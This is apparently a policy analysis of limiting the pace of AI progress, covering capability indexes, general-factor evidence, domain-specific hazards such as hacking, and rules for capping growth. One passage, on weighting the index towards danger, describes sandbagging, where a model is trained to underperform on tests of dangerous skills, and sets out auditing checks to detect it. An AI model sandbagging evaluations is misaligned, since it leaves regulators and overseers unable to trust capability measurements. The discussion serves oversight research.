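A supporter of single-rate pacing can accept that AI is far better at some tasks than at others and still want one limit for everything. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming and science too, so perhaps all these skills grow from one root. As an argument for a single limit, this has three steps:

1. Scores on different tests rise together.
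2. They do so because one underlying ability, a general factor, drives them all.
3. Limiting the growth of that factor therefore limits growth in every domain.

The evidence for the first step is strong. The second is unproven, and the third would not follow even if the second were true.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the idea of a general factor to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real property of the mind or just a summary of test scores. The same question matters for pacing AI, because a regulator can slow a general ability only if that ability is real.

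### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because weak models all score 0% on a hard test and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one, even when some are much better than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined many tests into one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores of models that took both an easy test and a hard one show how much harder the second test is, so a statistician can compare two models that never took the same test.

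The method assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark a single difficulty, D, on the same scale. The score to expect is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Take a benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.1. A model at 160 should score 73% on it, one at 170 should score 88%, and one at 180 should score 95%. Each model is ten points above the last, but the gains in test score shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7. METR's time horizon uses the same curve, with the logarithm of human working time in place of D.

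A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict the real scores. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine where the scale starts. They also cannot determine how large a point is. Epoch AI settles both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The zero is arbitrary, so these numbers do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

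Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. They modeled capability as a single number anyway to see how well the simplest method would work. It worked quite well, with predictions accounting for an average of 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

### Fourteen points a year

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

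When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is 14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings, or growth by a factor of 2^2.8 ≈ 7. The horizon would double every 4.3 months, the same rate METR measured for software from 2023 to 2025. If a regulator halved the pace to 7 points a year, the horizon would still double 1.4 times a year, growing 2.6-fold.

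This conversion is only approximate. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

to models that had both measurements, using their original scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. One doubling takes ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19 of their units. Since the 0.84 units between the two models correspond to 20 points on the present index, a doubling comes to about 4.5 points. At 4.5 points per doubling, the trend implies ninefold growth a year instead of sevenfold. The relationship may also have changed since, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive and the latest time horizons have doubled somewhat faster than the rule predicts. And METR's tasks are mostly software, so the conversion says nothing about biology or office work.

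The index is also too imprecise to show quickly whether companies are keeping to a limit. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. A detection is therefore good enough evidence to prompt an inspection, but weak evidence for a penalty.

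### The evidence that scores rise together

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as a second programming test would.

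Principal-component analysis gives a similar result. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and similar in size, so it is close to a plain average.

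Other researchers find an even larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer finds 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. For comparison, g usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. These percentages depend heavily on which tests the researchers include. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and short programs, whereas Epoch AI's collection also includes video, computer games and operating a desktop, where models can differ more.

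### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI offers two explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for the first component. If the deep explanation is right, one ability governs how well a model does at everything, so raising it improves every skill at once. If the contingent explanation is right, each skill takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers do all of that work. Both explanations predict roughly the same benchmark results.

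Slowing AI development would have different effects in the two worlds. In a deep world, where a single ability underlies performance across domains, a developer forced to slow down would have to slow down everywhere. In a contingent world, progress in each domain depends on how a developer divides its chips, data and staff. A developer with fewer of these could still devote most of them to improving its AI's hacking ability.

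Part of the common factor reflects when models were released. Newer models tend to be larger, with more data and better training methods, so they beat older ones on most tests regardless of what those tests have in common. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard to examine this in 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and 59.6% after Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts. With so few models, the size of this drop is very uncertain, and it could be zero. In Krakauer's data, the same adjustment lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

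Model size also explains some of the correlation between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation across 19 reasoning tasks. This factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

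After these adjustments, some models are still better all-round than others of the same age or size. But this doesn't settle whether their lead comes from one general ability or from separate improvements in each domain. A company with more money than its rivals can pay for better training in every domain separately, and its models will then lead in all of them.

The number of factors also depends on how the scores are modeled. When Kearns replaced the usual straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one, the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 37% of the shared variation, even before Kearns accounted for model size. A similar change to the analysis of Zhu's data instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. I would not base a law on a finding this sensitive to method.

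### What the average leaves out

Models score high on the second component in Epoch AI's analysis if they are relatively strong at long computer-based tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Anthropic's models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product of that focus, which is some evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI thinks the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

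Ho and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the errors of their index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The two analyses use largely the same data, so neither independently confirms the other.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contains four models, too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. That average means little, because removing what is nearly a plain average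 from five sets of scores pushes the remaining correlations towards −1/4 whatever the data. It is more interesting that advanced mathematics stayed linked to difficult science questions, and simple arithmetic to short programming exercises.

To test whether the extra dimensions help to predict anything, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. For benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, so the average is nearly enough for someone choosing a chatbot. The improvement was small but consistent across the linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted worse than the average.

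The case for more dimensions is stronger when people take the tests too. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on doctorate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can represent both patterns. In 2026 researchers extended the ECI to four abilities, which they called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. Their model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-number version. It placed the best AI above every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists at agentic work, and below human experts at abstract puzzles.

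The four abilities are less well established than their names suggest. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and separate runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The results became consistent only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently. The data support more than one dimension, but they are not yet enough to determine which dimensions a regulator should use.

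### Separate scores for mathematics, software and hacking

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the logistic formula but calculates a model's capability, C, from one domain's benchmarks. For mathematics and software, it takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and finds the C that best fits the model's results in that domain alone.

A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Weaker results elsewhere bring its general score down to 155. The five-point difference describes how this model's balance of abilities differs from that of other models. It does not show that AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at other things, or improving faster at it. *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, by a statistician who worked on these scores, reports that Claude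 models do better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than expected from their general scores.

Epoch AI warns against using the domain scores to compare long-term progress across domains, because its method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If AI had improved twice as much in mathematics as in software between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both domain scores would still go from 130 to 150, because Epoch AI fixes those two models at those values. The scores can show a sudden jump, or one company's models pulling ahead in a domain. But they can't show whether one domain has been improving faster than another for years, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

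The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 and refit the whole model to produce a Cyber ECI. A limit on the general index would therefore barely reflect progress in hacking, one of the most hazardous domains.

Epoch AI cautions that specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own field, because poor results elsewhere pull down the estimate of C. For example, on 2 November 2023, two developers released models of about the same size. Yi-34B, a general model, scores 117 on the index, while DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, scores 96. That gap is about as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a general score, so a tool that only designs proteins would not get one.

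### Why a limit on the factor does not limit every domain equally

Even in a deep world, domains could grow at different speeds. Write a model's ability in domain i as

yᵢ = λᵢG + sᵢ

where G is the general factor, λᵢ is how strongly the domain depends on it, and sᵢ is skill peculiar to that domain. If λ is 4 for hacking and 1 for office work, each unit of growth in G adds four units to hacking and one to office work. Halving the growth of G halves both contributions, but hacking still gains four times as much. Whether that is slow enough depends on how fast defences improve. Any growth in sᵢ, for instance from training on hacking exercises alone, escapes the limit entirely.

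High correlations between test scores do not rule out different rates of progress, because a correlation ignores the size of the changes. If one score rises by 1 point every year and another by 4, their correlation is exactly 1. Factor analyses usually also rescale every test to the same spread, which removes any difference in growth. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation across Krakauer's five benchmarks, yet scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of this difference arises because MMLU scores were already approaching their ceiling.

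Long periods make the problem worse. Epoch AI points out that METR's data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and that almost any benchmark would rank models released so far apart in the same order. A hacking test and a translation test would both rank the 2025 model higher, even if hacking had improved ten times as much. Rankings are more likely to differ for models released within a few months of each other, and those are the models a pacing rule has to cover.

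A factor that explains most of the variation can miss the part that matters for safety. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If hacking scores rise by 14 points a year, like the general index, that lead is about 8 points. If hacking were one of 41 equally weighted parts of a simple average, the lead would raise the average by only 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in any frontier model's score. It would be statistically reasonable to ignore so small a change, but a bank or hospital couldn't ignore a model that can break into its software.

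### Whether the scale has real intervals

A limit of a fixed number of points a year assumes that every point represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the intervals come from the formula rather than from AI. Under the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on a given benchmark takes one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two. Another curve would give different intervals, and Lewis notes that a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom fits Epoch AI's data just as well.

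Changing the curve would alter only the details. Lewis is more worried that the method assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data show only how the models rank. Benchmark designers also target tasks that current models do poorly, so the mix of tests changes as models improve. From 2024 onwards, designers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the new reasoning models. Lewis suggests that this could explain at least part of the acceleration in the index, but admits that the evidence is far from conclusive.

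The choice of scale changes what a steady pace means. Suppose that a law lets the time horizon grow by ten hours a year, starting from ten hours. Using Epoch AI's rule of 5 points per doubling, the same law looks like this on the index:

| Year | Permitted horizon | Doublings that year | Index points that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 hours | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 30 hours | 0.58 | 2.9 |
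| 3 | 40 hours | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 50 hours | 0.32 | 1.6 |

The pace is constant in hours, but in index points it falls by two-thirds in three years. A constant pace of 5 index points a year would let the horizon double every year, reaching 160 hours by the fourth. Neither scale is the true one, so legislators would have to choose between very different policies that could both be called "steady growth".

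There is no correct mix of tests either. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic began publishing its own version of Epoch AI's index with Mythos Preview, using the same method but adding internal benchmarks. Two such indexes can give different rates of progress for the same models even if neither contains an error.

Countries could agree to limit AI progress to 7 index points a year and keep to it, so a defender of single-rate pacing could argue that a legal limit needs only an agreed unit, not a natural one. But to judge whether 7 points is slow enough, the countries would have to compare the growth of AI with how fast hospitals, software companies or schools adapt, which isn't measured in index points.

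The index is still useful for some purposes despite this objection. If one model scores well above another, it is probably more capable, whatever the true distance between them. Lewis also thinks people can roughly rank large gaps, just as they can tell that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. A rule that forbids models above a certain level until developers meet a safety condition needs only this kind of ranking, so it is easier to justify than a yearly growth rate. For particular hazards, Lewis recommends more concrete signs. In cybersecurity, these include recorded attacks, newly reported software flaws, hacking tests and the price of insurance. These signs are also imperfect, but each concerns a specific domain and can be compared with what defenders in that domain can handle.

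## Why a limit on the average can fail

A yearly limit on an index of AI capability could fail even if the index had perfect units and covered every domain. Governments could agree on the limit and keep to it while AI got better at hacking faster than anyone could repair software. The index combines all domains into one number, so slow growth in one domain leaves room for fast growth in another. Harm does not average out in this way, so AI's slow progress in accounting would not help a hospital whose records attackers had encrypted.

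### The argument in symbols

Let gᵢ be the yearly growth of AI capability in domain i, and let aᵢ be that domain's adaptation rate, both in points on a common scale. The index gives each domain a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. A single-rate rule with a ceiling of c points a year requires

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ ≤ c

whereas safety requires

gᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every hazardous domain i.

The rule sets a single condition on the sum across domains, but safety requires meeting a separate condition in each hazardous domain. Following the rule therefore does not guarantee safety.

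If every other domain stands still, domain i can grow by c/wᵢ points a year without breaking the rule. The rule therefore guarantees safety only if c ≤ wᵢaᵢ for every hazardous domain, so c must be very low when there are many domains and each has a small weight. This assumes that AI does not get worse at anything. If a developer let one skill decline, another could grow even faster without breaking the rule.

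Epoch AI fits the ECI to test results instead of averaging them, but weak results on some benchmarks still offset strong results on others, much as they would in an average.

### An invented example

In this invented example, AI improves by 20 points a year at cyberattack, 16 at mathematics and 6 at office work. The three domains have equal weights, so the average is 14 points, which matches the yearly growth that Epoch AI measured on its index. Society can absorb yearly gains of 6, 12 and 5 points in the same domains. A regulator decides to halve the pace, to an average of 7.

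| Domain | Growth without a limit | Adaptation rate | Every domain halved | Same average, different mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | 20 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Office work | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 14 | | 7 | 7 |

If developers slow every domain by half, AI hacking ability still grows 4 points a year faster than defences can absorb. Society also gives up 4 points of harmless progress in mathematics and 2 in office work. The limit does help, because without it AI hacking ability would outpace defences by 14 points a year, and the gap after three years would be 42 points instead of 12.

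But developers could also comply without slowing every domain by half. Growth of 20, 1 and 0 also averages 7, and cyberattack would improve as fast as it did before the limit. Society would lose nearly all the progress in mathematics and office work and get no extra protection. To rule out every such mix, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling on the average to 2 points a year if it were concerned only with cyberattack, or to about 1.7 if it also wanted to protect office work.

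Developers are unlikely to abandon office work, which has many paying customers, but under a limit on average progress they might favor the skills that earn them the most. At present those are largely in programming, and models that program better tend to be better at hacking. The mix of capabilities could therefore become more dangerous without anyone intending it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found a similar weakness in uniform rules for adopting a new technology. In their model, firms in many sectors choose when to switch from an old technology to a faster-growing one that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back, and each firm bears only part of the damage. A uniform tax can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order in which firms switch. Those that would bear the least damage themselves still go first,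 even if their use of the technology would harm society the most. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which may be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy.

A uniform tax produces the best outcome only if the sectors that are most dangerous for society are also the most dangerous for the firms in them. Acemoglu and Lensman find that otherwise, combining the tax with a temporary ban in the most harmful sectors generally works better than using either alone. Their model describes how a technology is used rather than how its capabilities grow, but developers under an average limit would have the same kind of choice and the same reason to give up whatever is least valuable to them.

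### Defences adapt at different speeds

The adaptation rates in the example are invented too, but there is good evidence that real ones differ.

In cybersecurity, repair is now the slow part. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. By 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The average patch took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The count of 75 makes repair look slower than it was, since many reports were recent and some maintainers patch without an announcement. Still, the maintainers' requests are a clear case of people asking for a slower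 pace because they could not adapt any faster.

Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Six months later, open-source projects still had trouble checking AI reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

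A patch also protects only those who install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. The data end in October 2025, so patching had slowed before Mythos Preview existed. Meanwhile, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time attacks take from months to hours.

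Biological defences take longer to build. Governments and companies that support the 100 Days Mission want tests, treatments and vaccines to be available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. Even that would be seven times as long as the average patch took in Anthropic's project, and manufacturers would then have to supply whole populations. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warned in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (January 2026) that readiness was becoming more fragile. Its *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* reports that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and that most candidate products have not got past phase 1, the first small trials in people. If defences are getting weaker, the adaptation rate is below zero and no positive rate of AI progress in biology would be slow enough, so governments would have to rebuild the defences as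 well as slow AI progress.

Workers need even longer to adapt. A displaced worker may need a three-year degree, which still takes about three years if AI improves twice as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term "asymmetric acceleration" for the general problem that technology can speed up while human learning and institutional schedules do not. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

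Adaptation rates also depend on AI, most of all in cybersecurity, where defenders use the same models as attackers. Suppose that 2 of the 6 points that cyber defenders can absorb in the example come from AI tools, and that these tools improve in step with AI hacking. Halving the growth of both would lower the adaptation rate to 5, so hacking would outpace defence by 5 points a year, instead of the 4 expected if the adaptation rate stayed at 6. A limit that slows attack and defence together therefore improves safety less than a calculation with a fixed adaptation rate would suggest. It might help more if defenders got the new models first.

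### Dangers that begin at a threshold

Some dangers do not grow smoothly with capability. A model that can carry out nine-tenths of an attack on a power grid may do little damage, and a slightly better one may do a great deal. For such dangers, it matters when AI reaches the threshold as well as how fast it is improving.

If the best model is at level x, the threshold is at level θ and defenders need R years to prepare, then AI must not grow faster than

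g = (θ − x) / R.

Suppose the threshold is 160, the best model is at 150, and hospitals need two years to secure their networks. Growth of 6 points a year was within the adaptation rate in the example, but models growing at that rate reach the threshold in 20 months, four months before the hospitals are ready. The fastest safe rate is 5 points a year. If the best model is already at 158, that falls to 1 point a year, and if it is at 160, limiting growth can no longer help. Whether a yearly rate is safe therefore depends on the level at which it begins. Each domain has its own thresholds, so a single starting date for the limit may be early for one domain and late for another.

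Anthropic responded to a threshold of this kind by withholding Mythos Preview from the public and giving about 50 partners a head start on repairs. It expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon, and said in May 2026 that no company, including Anthropic, yet had strong enough safeguards for such models. The time defenders had to make repairs therefore depended on how soon another developer built one, regardless of Anthropic's own pace.

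Supporters of pacing disagree about when to begin. AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should start roughly when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would start strict pacing now, while others expect little benefit from starting early, because it mainly delays the milestone and adds less time after it. All of them want a moderate trial immediately so that governments can learn how to pace AI.

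### Why limiting compute has the same problem

A limit on training compute avoids arguments about benchmarks and how to weight them, but it can fail in the same way. The same chips can train a model on hacking exercises or on tax returns. For example, a developer might spend 30 units of compute on a general base model, 20 on training it to find software flaws and 50 on everything else. If a regulator cuts the total from 100 units to 50, the developer can comply by dropping everything else and leave the training for hacking unchanged.

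The compute shares that AI Futures Project proposes would also let a company spend its 5% for capability research on whichever capabilities it liked.

A compute limit slows the training of the base model, which every domain draws on, and it may slow hacking a good deal if most hacking ability comes from the base model. But better algorithms weaken the limit. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Under Nardo's limit of 58% more compute a year, a developer's effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 4.7 a year (1.58 × 3), and the developer could direct the gain to any domain.

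Barnett also examined whether tight limits on compute would stop researchers from finding better algorithms. He listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight modern AI chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute. These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher, but researchers under a cap would have used compute more carefully. Barnett did not ask which domains benefited from the innovations, but most of them reduce the compute needed for training or improve its results, whatever the model is learning.

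### A basket of benchmarks

In the 2023 discussion of Nardo's target, one reader suggested limiting results instead, by letting the average score on a basket of leading benchmarks rise by no more than a fixed percentage a year. This would count progress from every source, including the better algorithms that a compute limit misses. Another suggestion was to update the basket as people found new uses for AI, as statisticians update the basket used to measure inflation.

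Weighting AI's skills the way inflation indexes weight products would understate dangerous ones. To measure the cost of living, statisticians weight each product by how much households spend on it. If a regulator weighted AI's skills by how much people use them, hacking would count for very little. If its weight were 5% and the ceiling on the average were 7 points a year, hacking ability could grow by as much as 7 / 0.05 = 140 points a year. Households can buy less of a product when its price rises, but a bank cannot reduce its exposure to hackers by using AI more for translation.

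One participant noticed that the basket had another weakness, because it would reward developers for expanding into domains it did not measure. The suggested fix was to test the existing general models whenever a new domain appeared. Their scores, presumably low, would become the starting point, and scores in that domain could then rise by the same percentage as the rest of the basket. Specialised models could no longer overtake general ones in a new domain without that progress counting towards the limit.

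Adding a new domain to the average would help once somebody had noticed the domain and built a test for it, but a developer could make fast progress there in the meantime. The addition can also loosen the limit on other domains. If the invented example gains a fourth domain in which AI makes no progress, an average limit of 7 points permits 28 points of total growth instead of 21, so cyberattack could grow by 27 while mathematics grew by 1. Adding the domain avoids this problem only if it gets its own ceiling, and the rule is then no longer a limit on an average.

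The index that Ho and colleagues developed is the closest thing to such a basket today, but they did not build it for enforcement. Epoch AI takes some of the scores from developers' own reports, including those on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. That is reasonable for research, but a regulator could not let companies supply the measurements that decide whether they have broken the law.

### Weighting the index towards danger

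A regulator could instead give the most weight to the most dangerous skills. AI Futures Project suggests that the official measure might resemble the ECI but concentrate on risky capabilities, such as automating AI research. This is an improvement because progress in harmless domains would use up little of the limit, and slow progress there would no longer hide fast progress in dangerous ones.

Weighting the average works best when only one domain is dangerous. If cyberattack in the example has a weight of 80% and the other two domains have 10% each, a ceiling of 4.8 on the weighted average keeps cyberattack at or below 6 points a year, however progress is divided among the domains. But office work could still grow by up to 48 points a year, while society can absorb only 5 points of growth there.

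With several hazardous domains, the weights that give the most reliable protection are inversely proportional to the adaptation rates. The rule then becomes

g₁/a₁ + g₂/a₂ + … + gₙ/aₙ ≤ 1.

Each term is the share of a domain's adaptation rate that AI progress uses up. No domain can exceed its own rate, because its term alone would then be greater than 1. But the limit is much stricter than necessary. In the example, cyberattack could grow by 6 points only if the other two domains stood still. If all three used equal shares, they could grow by only 2, 4 and about 1.7 points, although society could absorb 6, 12 and 5 at the same time. The regulator also has to know every adaptation rate to calculate the weights. With that knowledge, it could set a separate limit for each domain, provided developers could keep to them.

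Weighting also gives developers, who normally want high scores, a reason to want low ones on the tests with the most weight, which are the ones that matter most for safety. A company might engage in sandbagging, which means training its model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. The regulator could also keep some tests private. The group proposes these checks for AI research, and auditors would need similar ones for hacking, biology and any other domain with a large weight.

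Even accurate scores can mislead, because the success rate at which a system starts to matter depends on the task. Lewis points out that an autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfect, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded. Hacking is often like the second case, because an attacker can try many targets and needs only one success. A rise from 0% to 2% on a hacking test might therefore matter more than a rise from 60% to 90%, but an average that gives hacking a fixed weight counts the second rise as much larger.

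### If every domain grew at the same rate

METR's comparison of nine benchmarks suggests that AI improves at similar rates in many domains, but a uniform limit would be good enough only if society also adapted at similar rates in each. If all three domains in the example grew by 14 points a year and a limit halved that to 7, growth in cyberattack and office work would still exceed what society can absorb, by 1 and 2 points respectively, while growth in mathematics would be 5 points below what it can absorb.

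The similar rates also come from a period when developers faced no limit. They could improve programming without giving up progress in other domains, except where those domains competed for chips and staff. Under a binding limit, each extra point of growth in one domain would require a point less in another, which would give developers a new reason to specialise. Past growth rates are therefore a poor guide to growth under the rule.

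Similar rates of progress would be more reassuring if they came from a general ability that developers could not split up, because growth of 20, 1 and 0 would then be impossible. Some pairs of domains are probably harder to separate than others. For example, a model that became much better at hacking would probably also become better at programming, but it might not become better at reading X-rays.

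### When a single rate works

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) provides the strongest theoretical support for a speed limit. In its model, a firm raises the level of a technology over time and cannot lower it. The firm and its regulator learn about the dangers both by scaling the technology up and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society would like because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator caps the level in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

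Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy in their framework, including taxes, offers a better worst-case guarantee than a cap across everything the firm might know or want. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself. If the firm goes up to the cap, the regulator gets what it wanted. If the firm stops short, it must have found a reason for caution, and if that reason is enough for a risk-loving firm, it should be enough for society too. The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to build defences.

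The proof assumes the technology has a single level. With several domains, a firm can stay under a limit on the average by slowing down in mathematics while advancing faster in hacking, and its restraint in mathematics then gives no information about the danger of hacking. The cap in the model also changes with the evidence, so the theorem does not support a rate that governments fix decades in advance.

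Some harms depend on the total amount of progress across domains. A legislature has limited time to deal with problems, whether they come from chatbots, hacking or job losses. Displaced translators and bookkeepers may compete for the same new jobs and places on training courses. Nardo's argument that shocks do more harm when they arrive together is strongest for these harms, and a limit on the average suits them even if growth is very uneven.

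A single rate can still work for dangers that belong to one domain if developers cannot change the mix much, the measure covers every hazardous domain, and the limit begins before AI reaches the important thresholds. The regulator then has to base the ceiling on the domain where society can absorb the smallest share of the growth. In the example this is cyberattack, where society can absorb 6 of the 20 points. Growth in every domain would have to fall to 30% of its present rate, which means an average of 4.2 points a year instead of 7.

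## Slowing everything to protect the most exposed domain

A limit on the average rate of progress fails because developers can shift progress from one domain to another. An alternative, pacing to the binding hazard, is to find the hazardous domain where defences are falling behind fastest and slow all AI progress until defences there can keep up. This protects more than a limit on the average but gives up more of AI's benefits. The large AI companies already use a form of it when they hold back a whole model because of one dangerous skill.

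### The minimum rule

As before, gᵢ is the yearly growth of AI capability in domain i without a limit, and aᵢ is the growth that society can absorb there. The rule multiplies growth in every domain by the same factor:

k = the smallest aᵢ / gᵢ among the hazardous domains, or 1 if all of them exceed 1.

The domain with the smallest ratio is the binding domain. No hazardous domain has a ratio below k, so k × gᵢ never exceeds aᵢ, and the rule meets every safety condition.

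In the invented example, cyberattack binds with a ratio of 6/20, so k is 0.3:

| Domain | Growth without a limit | Adaptation rate | Ratio | Growth under the rule | Absorbable growth given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 6 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Office work | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Average | 14 | | | 4.2 | 3.5 |

The last column shows how much more progress society could have absorbed in each domain. Under the rule, it gives up 7.2 points of progress in mathematics and 3.2 in office work to hold hacking at 6.

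The rule doesn't require measuring every domain on the same scale. The two rates in each ratio have the same unit, so the units cancel, and a regulator could measure hacking by time horizon and office work by the share of tasks that AI completes. The factor k also translates easily into calendar time. When k is 0.3, a year's worth of progress takes three years and four months.

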